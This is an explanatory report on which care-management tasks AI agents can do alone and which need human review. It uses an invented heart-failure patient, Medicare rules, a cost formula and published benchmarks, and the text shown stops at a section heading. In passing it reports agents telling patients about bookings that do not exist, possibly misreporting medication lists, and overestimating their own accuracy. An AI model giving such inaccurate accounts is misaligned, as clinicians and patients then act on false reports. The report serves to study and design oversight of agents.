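# Agentic AI in care management: which tasks can be safely automated and where human review must remain

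## What is care management, and what can an AI agent do in it?

Care management is the ongoing work a care team does outside medical visits to assess patients with complex or chronic needs, plan and coordinate their care, and stay in contact with them. Hospitals, primary care practices and insurers in the United States run care management programmes, and Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people, pays for several. Software companies now sell AI agents for parts of this work. These agents are programs built on a language model that can read a chart, phone a patient or fill in a form, taking several steps towards a goal without a prompt at each one.

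A care manager, usually a nurse or a social worker, is responsible for a patient's care plan and follow-up. Many hospitals use the title "case manager" for much the same job. The *Care Management Issue Brief*, published in 2015 by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), also lists pharmacists, dieticians, unlicensed health coaches and clergy among the people who do this work. It recommends that practices assign the more clinical tasks by training and licence, and it treats the patient's trust in the care manager as necessary for the work.

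### Neighbouring kinds of work

Utilization management is an insurer's review of whether a service is medically necessary and covered. A nurse at the insurer compares a request with written criteria and can approve it, ask for more information or pass it to a physician, who may refuse it. A care manager does not make these decisions. Marcotte and Liao (2020), however, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Care Management*, count utilization management as a branch of care management and use the term for efforts to cut unnecessary emergency visits and hospital stays. They say its main danger is that triage is imperfect, so a programme can deter patients from getting care they need. That seems a good reason to keep utilization management separate from care management when an agent makes the calls, because a fall in emergency visits might mean either that patients stayed well or that the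 agent discouraged them from going.

Clinicians are responsible for diagnosis and treatment. *Transitional Care Management Services* (2025), a billing booklet from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explains "medical decision making" as establishing diagnoses, assessing the status of a condition and selecting a management option. A care manager works from those decisions and reports back on how they are going. The roles overlap somewhat. A nurse who asks a patient whether she is more breathless than yesterday is, in a small way, assessing the status of a condition, but the physician decides whether to change the dose.

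Call centres also talk to patients, but mostly about matters outside care management. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) quotes a director at Amazon Web Services, a vendor, who said health systems tell the company that up to 60 percent of patient calls concern routine matters such as appointments, refills, portal access and opening hours. A patient starts that kind of call and it ends when she has her answer, whereas a care management team often starts the contact and continues it for weeks or months. For the first call after a hospital stay, Medicare's rule requires clinical staff who can deal with the patient's condition and with needs beyond scheduling, according to CMS.

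### The five steps, with one patient

Mrs. Doyle, an invented patient, is 74, lives alone and has diabetes. On a Friday the hospital sends her home after treating her for heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up. She has a bathroom scale and instructions to report her weight every morning.

*χ-Bench*, also written CHI-Bench (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), tests AI agents on healthcare workflows. It divides a nurse's care management into five phases that fit her case well.

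The first step is intake, when someone confirms the referral, checks eligibility, assigns a risk tier and opens the case. The referral may come from a hospital, an emergency department, a primary care doctor or an insurer's risk model. Much of this work is looking things up. For example, CMS's *Chronic Care Management Services* (2025) lists who qualifies for Medicare's main long-term programme: patients with two or more chronic conditions that are expected to last at least a year, or until death, and that put them at significant risk of death, sudden worsening or functional decline. A patient with heart failure and diabetes would very likely qualify. Assigning the risk tier takes more judgment, and the tier affects how much attention Mrs. Doyle gets.

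Next the care manager reviews the chart for diagnoses, trends in laboratory results, medication history, recent visits and social circumstances. At this stage, the care manager is mostly deciding what matters. This can include working out which medication list is right if the hospital's differs from the one the patient's own doctor keeps, and whether anyone read the blood test from the patient's last morning on the ward.

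Outreach is contact that the care team or its agent starts, by phone, text or portal message. The caller introduces the programme, asks for consent and holds a structured interview. AHRQ says a call after discharge should cover whether the patient understands the changes to her medicines, whether she knows which signs should send her to a doctor, what questions she still has about the hospital stay, and what follow-up she has. The caller also has to notice anything urgent. For example, Mrs. Doyle might mention that she slept in her armchair because she could not breathe lying flat, which is a sign of worsening congestion, according to the American Heart Association's *Managing Heart Failure Symptoms*.

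Under the rules that Chen and colleagues adopt, a formal assessment cannot begin until the patient has agreed, and she can leave the programme at any phase. Medicare also requires consent for chronic care management. Before billing, the practice must tell Mrs. Doyle that the service exists, that she may owe part of the cost, that only one practitioner can provide and bill for it in a given month, and that she can stop at any time, effective at the end of the month. It must then get her written or spoken consent and record both the explanation and her answer. CMS's list of what she must be told does not include whether a person or software will make the calls.

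The formal assessment covers four domains:

- **Clinical:** how well she controls each condition, how she manages at home, and any red flags.
- **Medication:** everything she takes, including supplements and drugs bought without a prescription, checked against the chart.
- **Behavioural health:** standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and suicide risk, a cognitive screen and substance use.
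- **Social needs:** housing, food, transport, money and isolation.

Scoring a depression questionnaire is arithmetic, but it takes judgment to tell whether Mrs. Doyle's short answers mean that she is well or that she wants to get off the phone. The domains also overlap. Marcotte and Liao point out that a diabetic patient on insulin may have dangerous blood sugar because she is short of food, which changing her dose can't fix.

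The last step is the care plan. Each problem in it must be based on a finding from the assessment, each goal needs a measure and a date, and each intervention needs an owner. For Mrs. Doyle, one problem might be the risk of fluid build-up. The goal would be a weight reading on at least 13 of the next 14 mornings, and the care manager would call the same day if a reading was missing. The decisions at this step are about which problems to put first, because a patient who has just come home can't work on nine at once and may not rank them as her nurse does. The care manager then finalises the plan or closes the case. Cases can also close early if the patient refuses, moves away or can't be reached, if a safety concern arises, or if the referral is a duplicate.

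### Her first two weeks

Medicare's rules for the 30 days after discharge set much of the timetable. Someone must contact Mrs. Doyle within two business days. A clinician must see her within seven calendar days if her case calls for highly complex decisions, or within 14 if the decisions are moderately complex. The clinician must also reconcile her medicines (settle on one correct list) by the date of that visit. If nobody reaches her after two separate, timely attempts, the practice can still bill if it meets the other requirements, but CMS expects it to keep trying. The table combines these duties with the five steps.

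| When | Task | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, day of discharge | Open the case and check eligibility | Her risk tier |
| By Monday | Read the discharge summary, compare medicine lists, look for outstanding tests | What to ask her first |
| By Tuesday | Reach her by phone, interview her, ask for consent | Whether she joins, and whether anything is urgent |
| Every morning | Take in her weight, chase a missing reading | Whether a change needs a call or a clinician |
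| First week | Book the visit and a ride, arrange services at home | What she can manage alone |
| By the visit | Reconcile her medicines | Which list is right |
| By the second Friday | Complete the assessment, draft the care plan, share it | Which problems come first |
| Whenever she calls | Answer her | Whether the question is routine or a symptom |

Mrs. Doyle went home on a Friday, so the two-business-day rule gives staff until Tuesday to speak to her, after she has spent four nights at home. The American Heart Association lists a weight gain of more than two or three pounds in a day, or five in a week, as a common first sign that heart failure is getting worse. She could gain that much by Sunday without anyone checking. Much of the appeal of an agent is that it could check on patients during gaps like this.

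### How an agent differs from older software

Suppose her weight rises by four pounds between Saturday and Sunday. A reminder system sends her the same message as the day before, asking her to step on the scale. A predictive risk score may have put her among the patients most likely to return to hospital, but somebody has to act on it. A chatbot can explain that sudden weight gain may mean fluid retention, but only if she asks.

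An agent can take in a patient's reading, look up her medicines in the chart, phone her, ask about her breathing, write a note and alert the nurse on call. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) defines an agent as a language model inside a "harness", with defined tools, permissions, configuration and objectives. The model produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness is ordinary software that carries out those requests, enforces the permissions, stores information between sessions and keeps the log.

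Tools connect an agent to other programs, such as the medical record, the phone line and the appointment book. Agents in CHI-Bench have 16 tools for care management. Permissions determine what each tool may do. An agent that can read Mrs. Doyle's medication list may misreport it to a nurse. If it can also write to the list, the mistake goes into the chart, where the next clinician may rely on it.

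Kantor argues that this changes supervision. The user of an agent has to govern a whole workflow, often after it has finished, rather than inspect an answer as a chatbot user does. An early error can spread through every later step until nobody can reconstruct what happened. Kantor gives no measurements to support this, but his argument explains why people who deploy agents need a few controls that a chatbot could mostly do without.

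The scope is the written list of what an agent may say, read, write and do, and for which patients. Mrs. Doyle's agent might be allowed to collect her weight, repeat the hospital's printed instructions and book a ride, but not to comment on her dose. The audit trail is a record of each input, action and output, complete enough for another person to reconstruct what happened. A recording of the call would not be enough by itself, because if the agent failed to alert anyone on Sunday, an investigator would need to know which weight it received, which limit it applied and whether the alert went out.

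A person can review an AI agent's work before or after it takes effect. In review before action, a person must approve the agent's output first, as when a nurse reads a draft care plan before it enters the chart. In review after action, the agent acts and a person later checks a sample of cases, or those that a rule selects, so an error can reach a patient before anyone has seen it. For example, a supervisor might check every twentieth ride booking, plus every call in which the patient mentioned pain.

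### Deployment in 2026

Health systems have mostly given agents administrative work, their executives told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, used one to sort more than 150,000 computer support tickets in five months, and uses others to cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. Home care looks similar. TheKey, a large US provider, is introducing an agent that finds a replacement when a caregiver calls in sick. An executive at Modivcare, which offers personal care and remote monitoring, told Home Health Care News that her company does not want to go first.

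Staff also have tools that read charts for them. At Sentara Health in Virginia and North Carolina, case managers can ask for a patient's history or for what changed in the last 24 hours, and each citation in the reply opens the source data, according to TechTarget's *How Sentara adapted clinical AI for case management*. The case manager still takes every action, so by Kantor's definition the tool is closer to a chatbot with access to the chart than to an agent. The same is probably true of some products with "agent" in their names. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* describes a product with voice commands, patient summaries and dictated charting, at first for hospital wards only.

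Agents that talk to patients mostly handle routine matters. Kayser reports that Amazon's agent can now manage inbound calls about bookings and prescription requests by itself. Luma Health (2026), another vendor, says its agents call or text patients to prepare them for procedures such as colonoscopy and send anything clinical to a nurse. In the company's press release, two health systems that use the product support this account.

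Duke Cancer Institute uses an agent for work closer to clinical care. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported in December that the institute was extending a voice agent to all eight of its locations after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure doesn't show whether callers got the right help. HonorHealth in Arizona uses agents to follow up with patients who, like Mrs. Doyle, have been discharged, but its chief transformation officer told Becker's Hospital Review that it was not yet expanding them to more departments. In the same article, Mass General Brigham's chief information officer said it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, and a Northwestern Medicine executive said high-stakes clinical use was "in the first inning".

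Vendors describe much more advanced use. Hippocratic AI (2026) claims that its agents, which "do not diagnose or prescribe", have had more than 250 million patient interactions across over 300 live clinical uses, with no safety issues. In August it launched products for chronic care management and for preventing readmissions. Both accounts could be true, since the company also sells to insurers and drug makers and a short call may count as an interaction. But its announcement does not break the total down by task, so readers can't tell how many of the interactions were like the call Mrs. Doyle needs by Tuesday.

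## How can one tell whether a task is safe to automate?

An agent will make mistakes at any task, so whether a task is safe to automate depends largely on what happens after a mistake. Someone can rebook a ride that Mrs. Doyle's agent booked for the wrong hour, but if the agent misses that she is short of breath, she may be back in hospital before anyone finds out. Five tests help tell such tasks apart, and a short calculation shows when it is worth paying a person to check the agent's work.

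### Five tests

One test of whether a task is safe to automate is whether someone can write down the correct result before the agent starts. A booking passes this test. Mrs. Doyle needs to see her cardiologist within seven days, and the clinic's calendar shows whether that visit is booked. This makes booking agents fairly easy to test. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes a booking agent built on an older model, GPT-4o, and tested on 680 invented scenarios. Each scenario had a list, written in advance, of the tool calls the agent should make and the things it must not do. The agent completed 91.8 percent of the scenarios. Even with a booking, the right answer can be unclear, and 11 of the 56 failures came from ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" when the patient is speaking on a Thursday. Deciding which of Mrs. Doyle's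 problems should come first in her care plan fails the test outright, because two good nurses could rank them differently and no answer key would settle it.

Some tasks have a correct answer that is hard to check, but software can check a booking by looking in the calendar. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), who work at Hippocratic AI, describe the company's method in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. In audits of thousands of scheduling interactions, the company's agent told patients about nonexistent bookings 0.49 percent of the time. A checker that consults the scheduling system during the call cut this to 0.13 percent. A second check caught the rest within minutes of the call, which left staff time to phone the patient back. These are the company's own figures, but the method is sound and any clinic could copy it.

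A chart summary is hard to check for omissions. A nurse can compare every sentence with its source and still not notice that the agent left out a blood test. To be sure that nothing is missing, she has to read the chart, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* that the most important errors may be omissions, such as a missed potassium value.

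Timing also matters, because staff can only undo an error harmlessly if they find it before it hurts the patient. They can fix a ride booked for the wrong hour on Thursday if somebody checks the bookings on Wednesday. Wrong advice about symptoms can hurt the patient before anyone reviews it. If the agent tells Mrs. Doyle on Sunday that her four-pound weight gain can wait until her visit, a supervisor who listens to the recording on Monday afternoon will find the error, but Mrs. Doyle may already be in an ambulance. Chart entries fall in between, because a wrong medicine is easy to delete in the first few minutes but much harder to trace a week later, when other clinicians have acted on it.

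The fourth test is how bad the worst likely error would be. The word "likely" matters because any mistake could kill someone with enough bad luck. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* similarly rates a task by the highest plausible harm in the workflow. If the agent gives Mrs. Doyle the wrong directions to the car park, she will probably be late. If it is monitoring her morning weights and misses a build-up of fluid, she could die. The same task could also pass for one patient and fail for another. Zhu and colleagues point out that scheduling a follow-up visit is usually low risk, but the risk is higher when the patient has severe symptoms, recent low blood pressure or rising creatinine (a sign of worsening kidney function).

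Finally, does the task require consent, trust or weighing a patient's values? Reminding Mrs. Doyle of a visit she has already agreed to requires little of these. Asking her to join the programme requires her consent, and she has to understand what she is agreeing to. An agent could read out every sentence that Medicare requires, hear "yes" and complete the record correctly even if she had understood nothing. Her values matter when, for example, she wants to skip her water tablet on Sundays so that she can sit through church. There is a medical limit to how flexible anyone should be about this. Within that limit, the answer depends on how much church matters to her, and she may only tell that to someone she trusts.

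A task that passes all five tests is a good candidate for an agent to do alone. If a task fails one, an agent may still be able to do it with a person reviewing the output. But review costs money, and checking work such as bookings takes up time nurses could spend talking to patients.

### When review pays

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, *H* the harm in dollars from an error that nobody catches, and *r* the cost of reviewing one item. Without review, each item carries an expected harm of *e* × *H*. With review, the clinic pays *r* on every item and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *r* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. Review is the cheaper option when

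*r* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *H* < *e* × *H*

which simplifies to

*e* × *d* × *H* > *r*.

An item is worth reviewing when the harm the reviewer can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of the review. This assumes that she catches errors in time and that fixing them costs nothing extra. *H* must also include harm to the patient, such as Mrs. Doyle's wasted morning, which a clinic would leave out if it counted only its own bills.

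The two cases below are illustrations, and all of their inputs are invented.

| | Wrong clinic time | Missed worsening heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught, *d* | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harm of an uncaught error, *H* | $50 | $20,000 |
| Harm prevented per review, *e* × *d* × *H* | $0.45 | $140 |
| Cost of a review, *r* | $2 | $15 |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |
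| Error rate at which review breaks even | 4.4% | 0.11% |

Reviewing 1,000 bookings would cost the clinic $2,000 and prevent $450 of harm, while reviewing 1,000 heart failure check-ins would cost $15,000 and prevent $140,000 of harm.

The result for bookings is sensitive to the assumed $2 cost of review. Hasan and colleagues estimate from industry figures that a receptionist makes a booking in three minutes at $15 an hour, or 75 cents. At that wage $2 buys eight minutes, a long time to check one appointment. A half-minute check would cost about 13 cents, which would make review worthwhile. A software lookup, like the one at Hippocratic AI, should cost even less. The heart failure result is much more robust. Review would still be worthwhile if the nurse caught only 8 percent of the agent's misses. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so nobody should assume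 a catch rate of 70 percent without measuring it.

Review can be worthwhile without making a task safe to automate. In the heart failure case, the agent misses ten worsening patients in every 1,000 check-ins; the nurse catches seven of them, and three go unnoticed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many a nurse would miss if she made the calls herself, which the formula doesn't take into account.

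*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version of this rule for an agent that decides for itself when to ask a human. The agent should ask whenever its estimated chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the human's time divided by the cost of an error. The model assumes the human's answer is correct, so this is the same rule with *d* set to 1. With the heart failure figures, the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.9 percent sure.

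### Where the rule fails

A clinic that has just started using an agent doesn't know the agent's error rate, *e*. Staff can estimate it by checking a sample, but ruling out rare errors takes a large sample. If a reviewer checks 300 cases and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the heart failure agent was below its break-even rate of 0.11 percent, she would need about 2,800 cases without an error, assuming she catches every error. Few care management programmes will have that many checked cases when they start. Until they do, it seems safer to review every case in which an error could be serious.

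An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for its measured accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy at tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, then compared these estimates with the models' actual accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. None of the tasks was medical, so the exact share may not carry over to care management, but mathematically, consistent overconfidence or underconfidence still makes an agent's decisions worse on average.

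The formula also treats errors as independent of each other, but an agent's errors may not be. If a software update makes the agent skip the last page of every discharge summary, where the hospital lists pending test results, the agent will miss those tests for every patient who goes home that week. A nurse having a bad day affects only her own patients. Kantor argues that agents running in parallel fail in the same way because they share model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and that medicine's safeguards were designed for the slower pace of human error.

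Shared errors make review more valuable, because a reviewer who finds one skipped page can warn everyone about the rest. They may also do more harm. Most teams can manage fifty patients who get worse over a year, but fifty in one weekend would overwhelm the nurse on call.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group of patients. Mukherjee and colleagues report that generic speech recognition for Arabic often has a word error rate above 30 percent on the names of medicines, and that systems can mishear a Spanish speaker's "sí" as the letter C. Their company combines several recognisers to reduce such errors in Arabic, but not every clinic will buy a product that does this. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients speak Arabic, and the agent gets the appointment time wrong for 10.5 percent of them and 0.5 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is still 1 percent, so by the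 first case above nobody should review its bookings. For the Arabic speakers alone, though, each $2 review would prevent about $4.70 of harm on average.

So a clinic should at least work out the rule separately for each group. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) goes further. It recommends that hospitals set the minimum acceptable performance for each group before they deploy a high-impact system, and respond to a shortfall with anything from closer human review to suspension. But small groups produce few cases, so their error rates are the hardest to measure.

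Consent doesn't fit the formula. Suppose the agent fails to tell one patient in 100 that she may owe part of the cost, and someone values the average harm at $20. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only 20 cents of harm per call, so a $2 check would cost more than it saves. But Mrs. Doyle is entitled to that explanation whatever the check costs. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scheme for grading models' answers to medical cases, flags critical safety breaches separately, and good marks elsewhere can't cancel the flag. Consent should likewise be a condition that the agent has to meet before anyone counts savings.

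### Tying an agent's permissions to clinical risk

Several published schemes sort an agent's actions by risk and set the level of human control for each. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes three levels for kidney care. Zhu and colleagues propose four for heart failure.

| Risk | Thongprayoon and colleagues, kidney care | Zhu and colleagues, heart failure |
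|---|---|---|
| Low: the agent acts alone | Track laboratory values, spot missing tests, draft notes | Flag a missing follow-up visit, write patient education from an approved template |
| Medium: a clinician confirms first | Propose a change of medicine, recommend a specialist | Suggest an overdue kidney test after a change of medicine |
| High: a clinician stays in control | Start or stop immune-suppressing drugs, make risky changes to dialysis | Diagnose, start or adjust a medicine, assess worsening heart failure |
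| Critical: a clinician takes command | No separate level | Shock, severe excess of potassium, fluid in the lungs |

The schemes classify the easy cases the same way but differ on some that matter to care managers. A proposal to raise Mrs. Doyle's dose, if it followed a guideline, would be medium risk under the first scheme and high risk under the second. The levels can also be hard to tell apart. Thongprayoon and colleagues let the agent identify a missing test by itself but want a clinician to approve a suggestion for additional testing. A message such as "no potassium result since her dose changed" identifies a missing test and also hints that someone should order it.

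Both schemes are meant to be flexible. Thongprayoon and colleagues expect stricter limits in intensive care than in routine monitoring of chronic disease. They also want ordinary code to enforce certain prohibitions that the model can't override, such as a ban on ordering kidney-damaging drugs for patients whose kidney function is already very low. Zhu and colleagues would let the risk level change with the patient's condition. That suits Mrs. Doyle, whose follow-up booking is routine on Friday but more urgent on Sunday, when her weight is up four pounds. But someone or something has to notice the change, and if that is the agent, its permission to act alone depends on a clinical judgment it would not be allowed to make alone.

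*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* has four tiers, from administrative errors to errors that could cause immediate harm. It found no fully autonomous systems among those it reviewed. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* defines its levels by how much a system can do by itself, then assigns responsibility for decisions and supervision at each one.

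This sorting is partly a response to dissatisfaction with the phrase "human in the loop", which means only that a person takes part somewhere in the process. Yang and colleagues argue that governance must go further and set clear limits on autonomy, rules for escalation and minimum conditions for meaningful human control. Zhu and colleagues call a blanket requirement "too vague", and Kantor dismisses it as a "checkbox nod". They have a good case, since a nurse who approves 200 call summaries in the last ten minutes of her shift meets the requirement without having time to read them. In terms of the review rule, the requirement adds *r* but sets no minimum for *d*. An adequate standard would specify which actions need approval, what the reviewer must look at, how long she has and whether she can stop the agent.

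The critics haven't fully solved this problem either. Zhu and colleagues require "clinician confirmation" for medium-risk tasks and "human-in-the-loop" for high-risk ones, without explaining how the two differ. No one has shown that these schemes make patients safer. Zhu and colleagues' scheme is conceptual, Thongprayoon and colleagues wrote a narrative review, and Yang and colleagues state that their framework still needs validation. The schemes are best read as careful proposals by people who know the clinical work.

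### A scheduling agent still hears about chest pain

Scheduling passes most of the tests above, but confining an agent to scheduling doesn't by itself make it safe. Although the restriction protects patients by preventing the agent from changing a dose, they can still tell it anything on the phone, including things unrelated to scheduling.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that patients mention at least one symptom in 2.74 percent of Hippocratic AI's scheduling calls, or about one call in 36. They describe a woman who had fallen several times and hit her head, felt severely weak and feared that she had injured her hip. The agent transferred her to a staff member instead of booking a routine appointment. The company chose this successful example, but it shows how much clinical information can come up in a call that any scheme would classify as administrative.

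Human receptionists have always had to spot urgent problems in routine requests. *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* describes a general practice receptionist who was working through routine requests when she found one from a patient with a mental health condition who wanted a sick note renewed. The message mentioned feeling suicidal, so she moved it to the urgent list. Staff had been arguing about whether receptionists were marking too many cases as urgent. The doctors decided to carry the risk in uncertain cases themselves, and told her to mark a case urgent "if in doubt" and leave the decision to the duty doctor.

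The clinic in *The Registered Nurse Prescriber-Led Triage–Treatment–Continuity Model in Family Medicine* gives its office assistants a one-page list of signs of heart attack, stroke and uncontrolled bleeding. The assistants don't diagnose. For a possible stroke, a single sign or the assistant's own concern is enough to start the emergency response. The people who do the booking therefore also watch for danger, whether or not it is in their job description. If a clinic replaces them with an agent, it has to give that duty to the agent or to someone else, or it will lose a safeguard it may not have known it had.

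Designers have tried to handle this with fixed rules that run before the language model. Hasan and colleagues' booking agent compares each message with lists of phrases in English and Arabic. If the message matches an emergency, the patient gets a fixed instruction to seek emergency help and the message never reaches the model. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes an agent with similar rules for patients who have just left hospital. Reports of chest pain, severe bleeding or suicidal thoughts go straight to a clinician, while appointment requests go to non-clinical handlers. Such rules are predictable and easy to audit. Hasan and colleagues' agent passed 144 of 150 safety scenarios, which combined emergencies with requests for diagnoses and medical advice. They report that it escalated the emergencies correctly, but they don't explain the six failures.

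Fixed phrases can fail because patients don't always use them. Mrs. Doyle might ask for an afternoon appointment because she has been sleeping in her armchair and doesn't fall asleep until four. Sleeping in the armchair is the warning sign, but her message doesn't mention her chest or breathing. A system that puts each message into one category could easily treat it as a request for an afternoon slot.

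Asking a few clinical questions before booking would help with such cases, but would annoy a healthy person who only wants a flu shot. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that talk to patients, allows an agent to book without detailed clinical questions if the situation is clearly not an emergency, unless the patient takes three or more medicines or has a high-risk condition such as heart failure or uncontrolled diabetes. This rule seems right, and its exception would apply to a large share of the people in care management.

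Written limits can also be less clear than they look. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) includes the instructions for an agent that collects symptoms for clinicians to review. The instructions forbid the agent to provide a diagnosis but also require it to fill in a "condition" field, with "flu" and "allergy" as examples, which most patients would call diagnoses.

The review rule gives a rough idea of how to supervise a scheduling agent. Suppose that one in 20 calls with symptoms is urgent, that the agent misses a tenth of those, and that the other figures are the same as in the heart failure case. A nurse who checked every scheduling call would prevent about $1.90 of harm per call at a cost of $15. If she checked only the calls in which the patient mentioned a symptom, she would prevent $70 of harm per call checked. Detecting that a symptom was mentioned is easier for software than assessing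 how serious it is, but the nurse will never hear the calls that the software misses. A check later in the day would probably be soon enough for swollen ankles, but if a patient reports chest pain, the agent has to stop booking and get the patient to emergency help during the call.

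## How well do agents handle records, paperwork and whole cases?

Agents do fairly well at single paperwork tasks, such as making a booking, and much worse at taking a care management case from referral to a finished care plan. Most of the evidence on paperwork comes from people who built or bought the software. Nearly all the evidence on whole cases comes from simulated patients, so it is better at showing where agents fail than at predicting how often they would fail in a real clinic.

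### Chart summaries

Sentara Health built its chart tool for case managers by adapting software from Regard, whose product its hospital doctors already used. The first version had one prompt, which collected the patient's course so far, risk factors and current status for the case manager's initial assessment. During the pilot, case managers asked for a summary of changes in the last 24 hours, and Regard added a second prompt to provide one. TechTarget reports that case managers now use the second prompt most, particularly on Mondays, when they need to catch up before discharge rounds.

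About 250 inpatient case managers received the tool in summer 2026, and more than 90 percent of them use it regularly. Sentara also tried it with ambulatory case managers, who look after patients outside the hospital. Between April and June, the number of patients they managed rose by nearly 20 percent and the number of encounters by 6 percent. When Sentara withdrew the tool, activity fell back towards its earlier level. This reversal makes the evidence stronger than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, although the pilot was small and the figures are Sentara's own. If both figures cover the same staff, encounters per patient fell by roughly a tenth. This may have been a sensible way to reach more people, or it may have left staff with too little time for each patient. TechTarget reports no patient outcomes that would show which.

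None of these figures measures accuracy. The tool's citations can help a case manager catch a drug Mrs. Doyle never took, but not a missing potassium result.

Of Sentara's two summaries, the 24-hour one should be easier to test for omissions. A nurse could read all of one day's notes for a sample of patients and count what the summary missed, which would take far too long for a ten-year history. But the time window might cause omissions. If it really is 24 hours, a summary produced at 8 a.m. on Monday would leave out Saturday's notes.

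Case managers have also started to use the tool for appeals against denied coverage, admission status and discharge placement. Testing its accuracy in one of these uses wouldn't show whether it is accurate in the others. If a briefing leaves out a fact, the case manager may still learn it when she talks to the patient, but an insurer may refuse an incomplete appeal.

### Referrals and bookings

PromptCare, a midsize healthcare provider in New Jersey, uses agents for the first steps of taking on a new patient. Its chief information officer, Phil Merrel, says in TechTarget's *Agentic AI streamlines PromptCare's operations* that the software receives the referral, converts the documents, loads them into the company's systems and checks whether the patient qualifies for the treatment. For a lung therapy, for example, the agent reads the medical record, pulls out the relevant passages and explains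 why the patient meets the criteria. A staff member then makes the final decision. Merrel says this part of the process used to take 15 days and now takes four.

This seems a good way to divide the work, because staff can quickly check a "yes" against the passages that support it. They would have more trouble checking a "no" caused by a passage the agent overlooked. Merrel also says that a run needs no human intervention if its confidence reaches a threshold such as 95 percent, and that staff handle the runs below the threshold and spot-check the others. He gives no error rates and doesn't explain how this fits with a person making every final decision. Perhaps the threshold applies only to steps such as document conversion. If it applies to eligibility, the spot checks matter a great deal, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models usually overestimate their own accuracy.

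Hasan and colleagues report that CareConnect, the booking agent that completed 91.8 percent of 680 invented scenarios, did worst at changing and cancelling appointments, with a success rate of 88.5 percent. In 21 of its 56 failures, the patient had conflicting requests, such as a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no openings, and the agent didn't find an alternative in the turns it had. In another 18, the conversation ran past six turns and the agent lost track of something the patient said earlier. Mrs. Doyle could cause both problems in one call if she asked for her own cardiologist on a day when her neighbour can drive, that doctor had no openings, and she mentioned the neighbour only at the start.

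Hasan and colleagues compare their agent with human receptionists, who they say succeed 85 percent of the time. But they took that number from industry sources and didn't test any receptionists on the same scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent is better.

Their data on individual tool calls are more useful. The agent made 3,462 calls, about five per scenario, and got 94.8 percent of them right. If errors had been spread randomly and each had made its scenario fail, only about 76 percent of scenarios would have succeeded. One likely reason the agent did better is that ordinary software checked every call for missing or invalid details and stopped all the wrong ones before they reached the database, so the agent could try again. Such checks cost almost nothing, and they protect patients from a model's mistakes without relying on the model to detect them.

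CareConnect scored 96 percent on its safety scenarios, so its failure rate was 4 percent, which applies only to calls that raise a safety problem. Mukherjee and colleagues found at Hippocratic AI that patients mention a symptom in 2.74 percent of scheduling calls. At that rate, a clinic that takes 10,000 scheduling calls a month would get 274 in which a patient mentions a symptom, and the agent would mishandle about 11 of them. Because the test used only 150 scenarios, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8.5 percent, or 5 to 23 calls a month. Even this range assumes that real callers are no harder to understand than invented ones.

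Whether 11 such calls a month are tolerable depends on what goes wrong in them. If the agent escalated every emergency, as Hasan and colleagues report, its safety failures presumably involved requests for advice or a diagnosis. Reading Mrs. Doyle the dose on her prescription is much less serious than telling her to double it, but each would count as one failure.

### Testing whole cases

Many tests of medical agents cover pieces of work shorter than a whole case. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), for example, describes tests of whether an agent can do a doctor's tasks in electronic health records. CHI-Bench tests whole cases. Chen and colleagues chose 75 tasks for it, 25 each in care management, utilization management and prior authorization, in which a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.

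The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare apps and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures, insurance rules and clinical guidelines. A care management task covers all five steps from intake to care plan, and the plan needs at least two nursing diagnoses, each with a target and an intervention. A language model plays the patient from a script that sets out what she will reveal and what would persuade her to join. The conversation is in text, and the agent has 30 minutes to finish.

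To score the agent, ordinary code first checks the saved records, for example to see whether the agent recorded consent before it began the assessment. Another language model then judges things such as whether the assessment answers come from the chart or the conversation, and whether the agent responded to warning signs. The agent must satisfy both to pass. Chen and colleagues tested 30 model-harness combinations three times on every task, for a total of 6,750 runs.

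### One attempt or three

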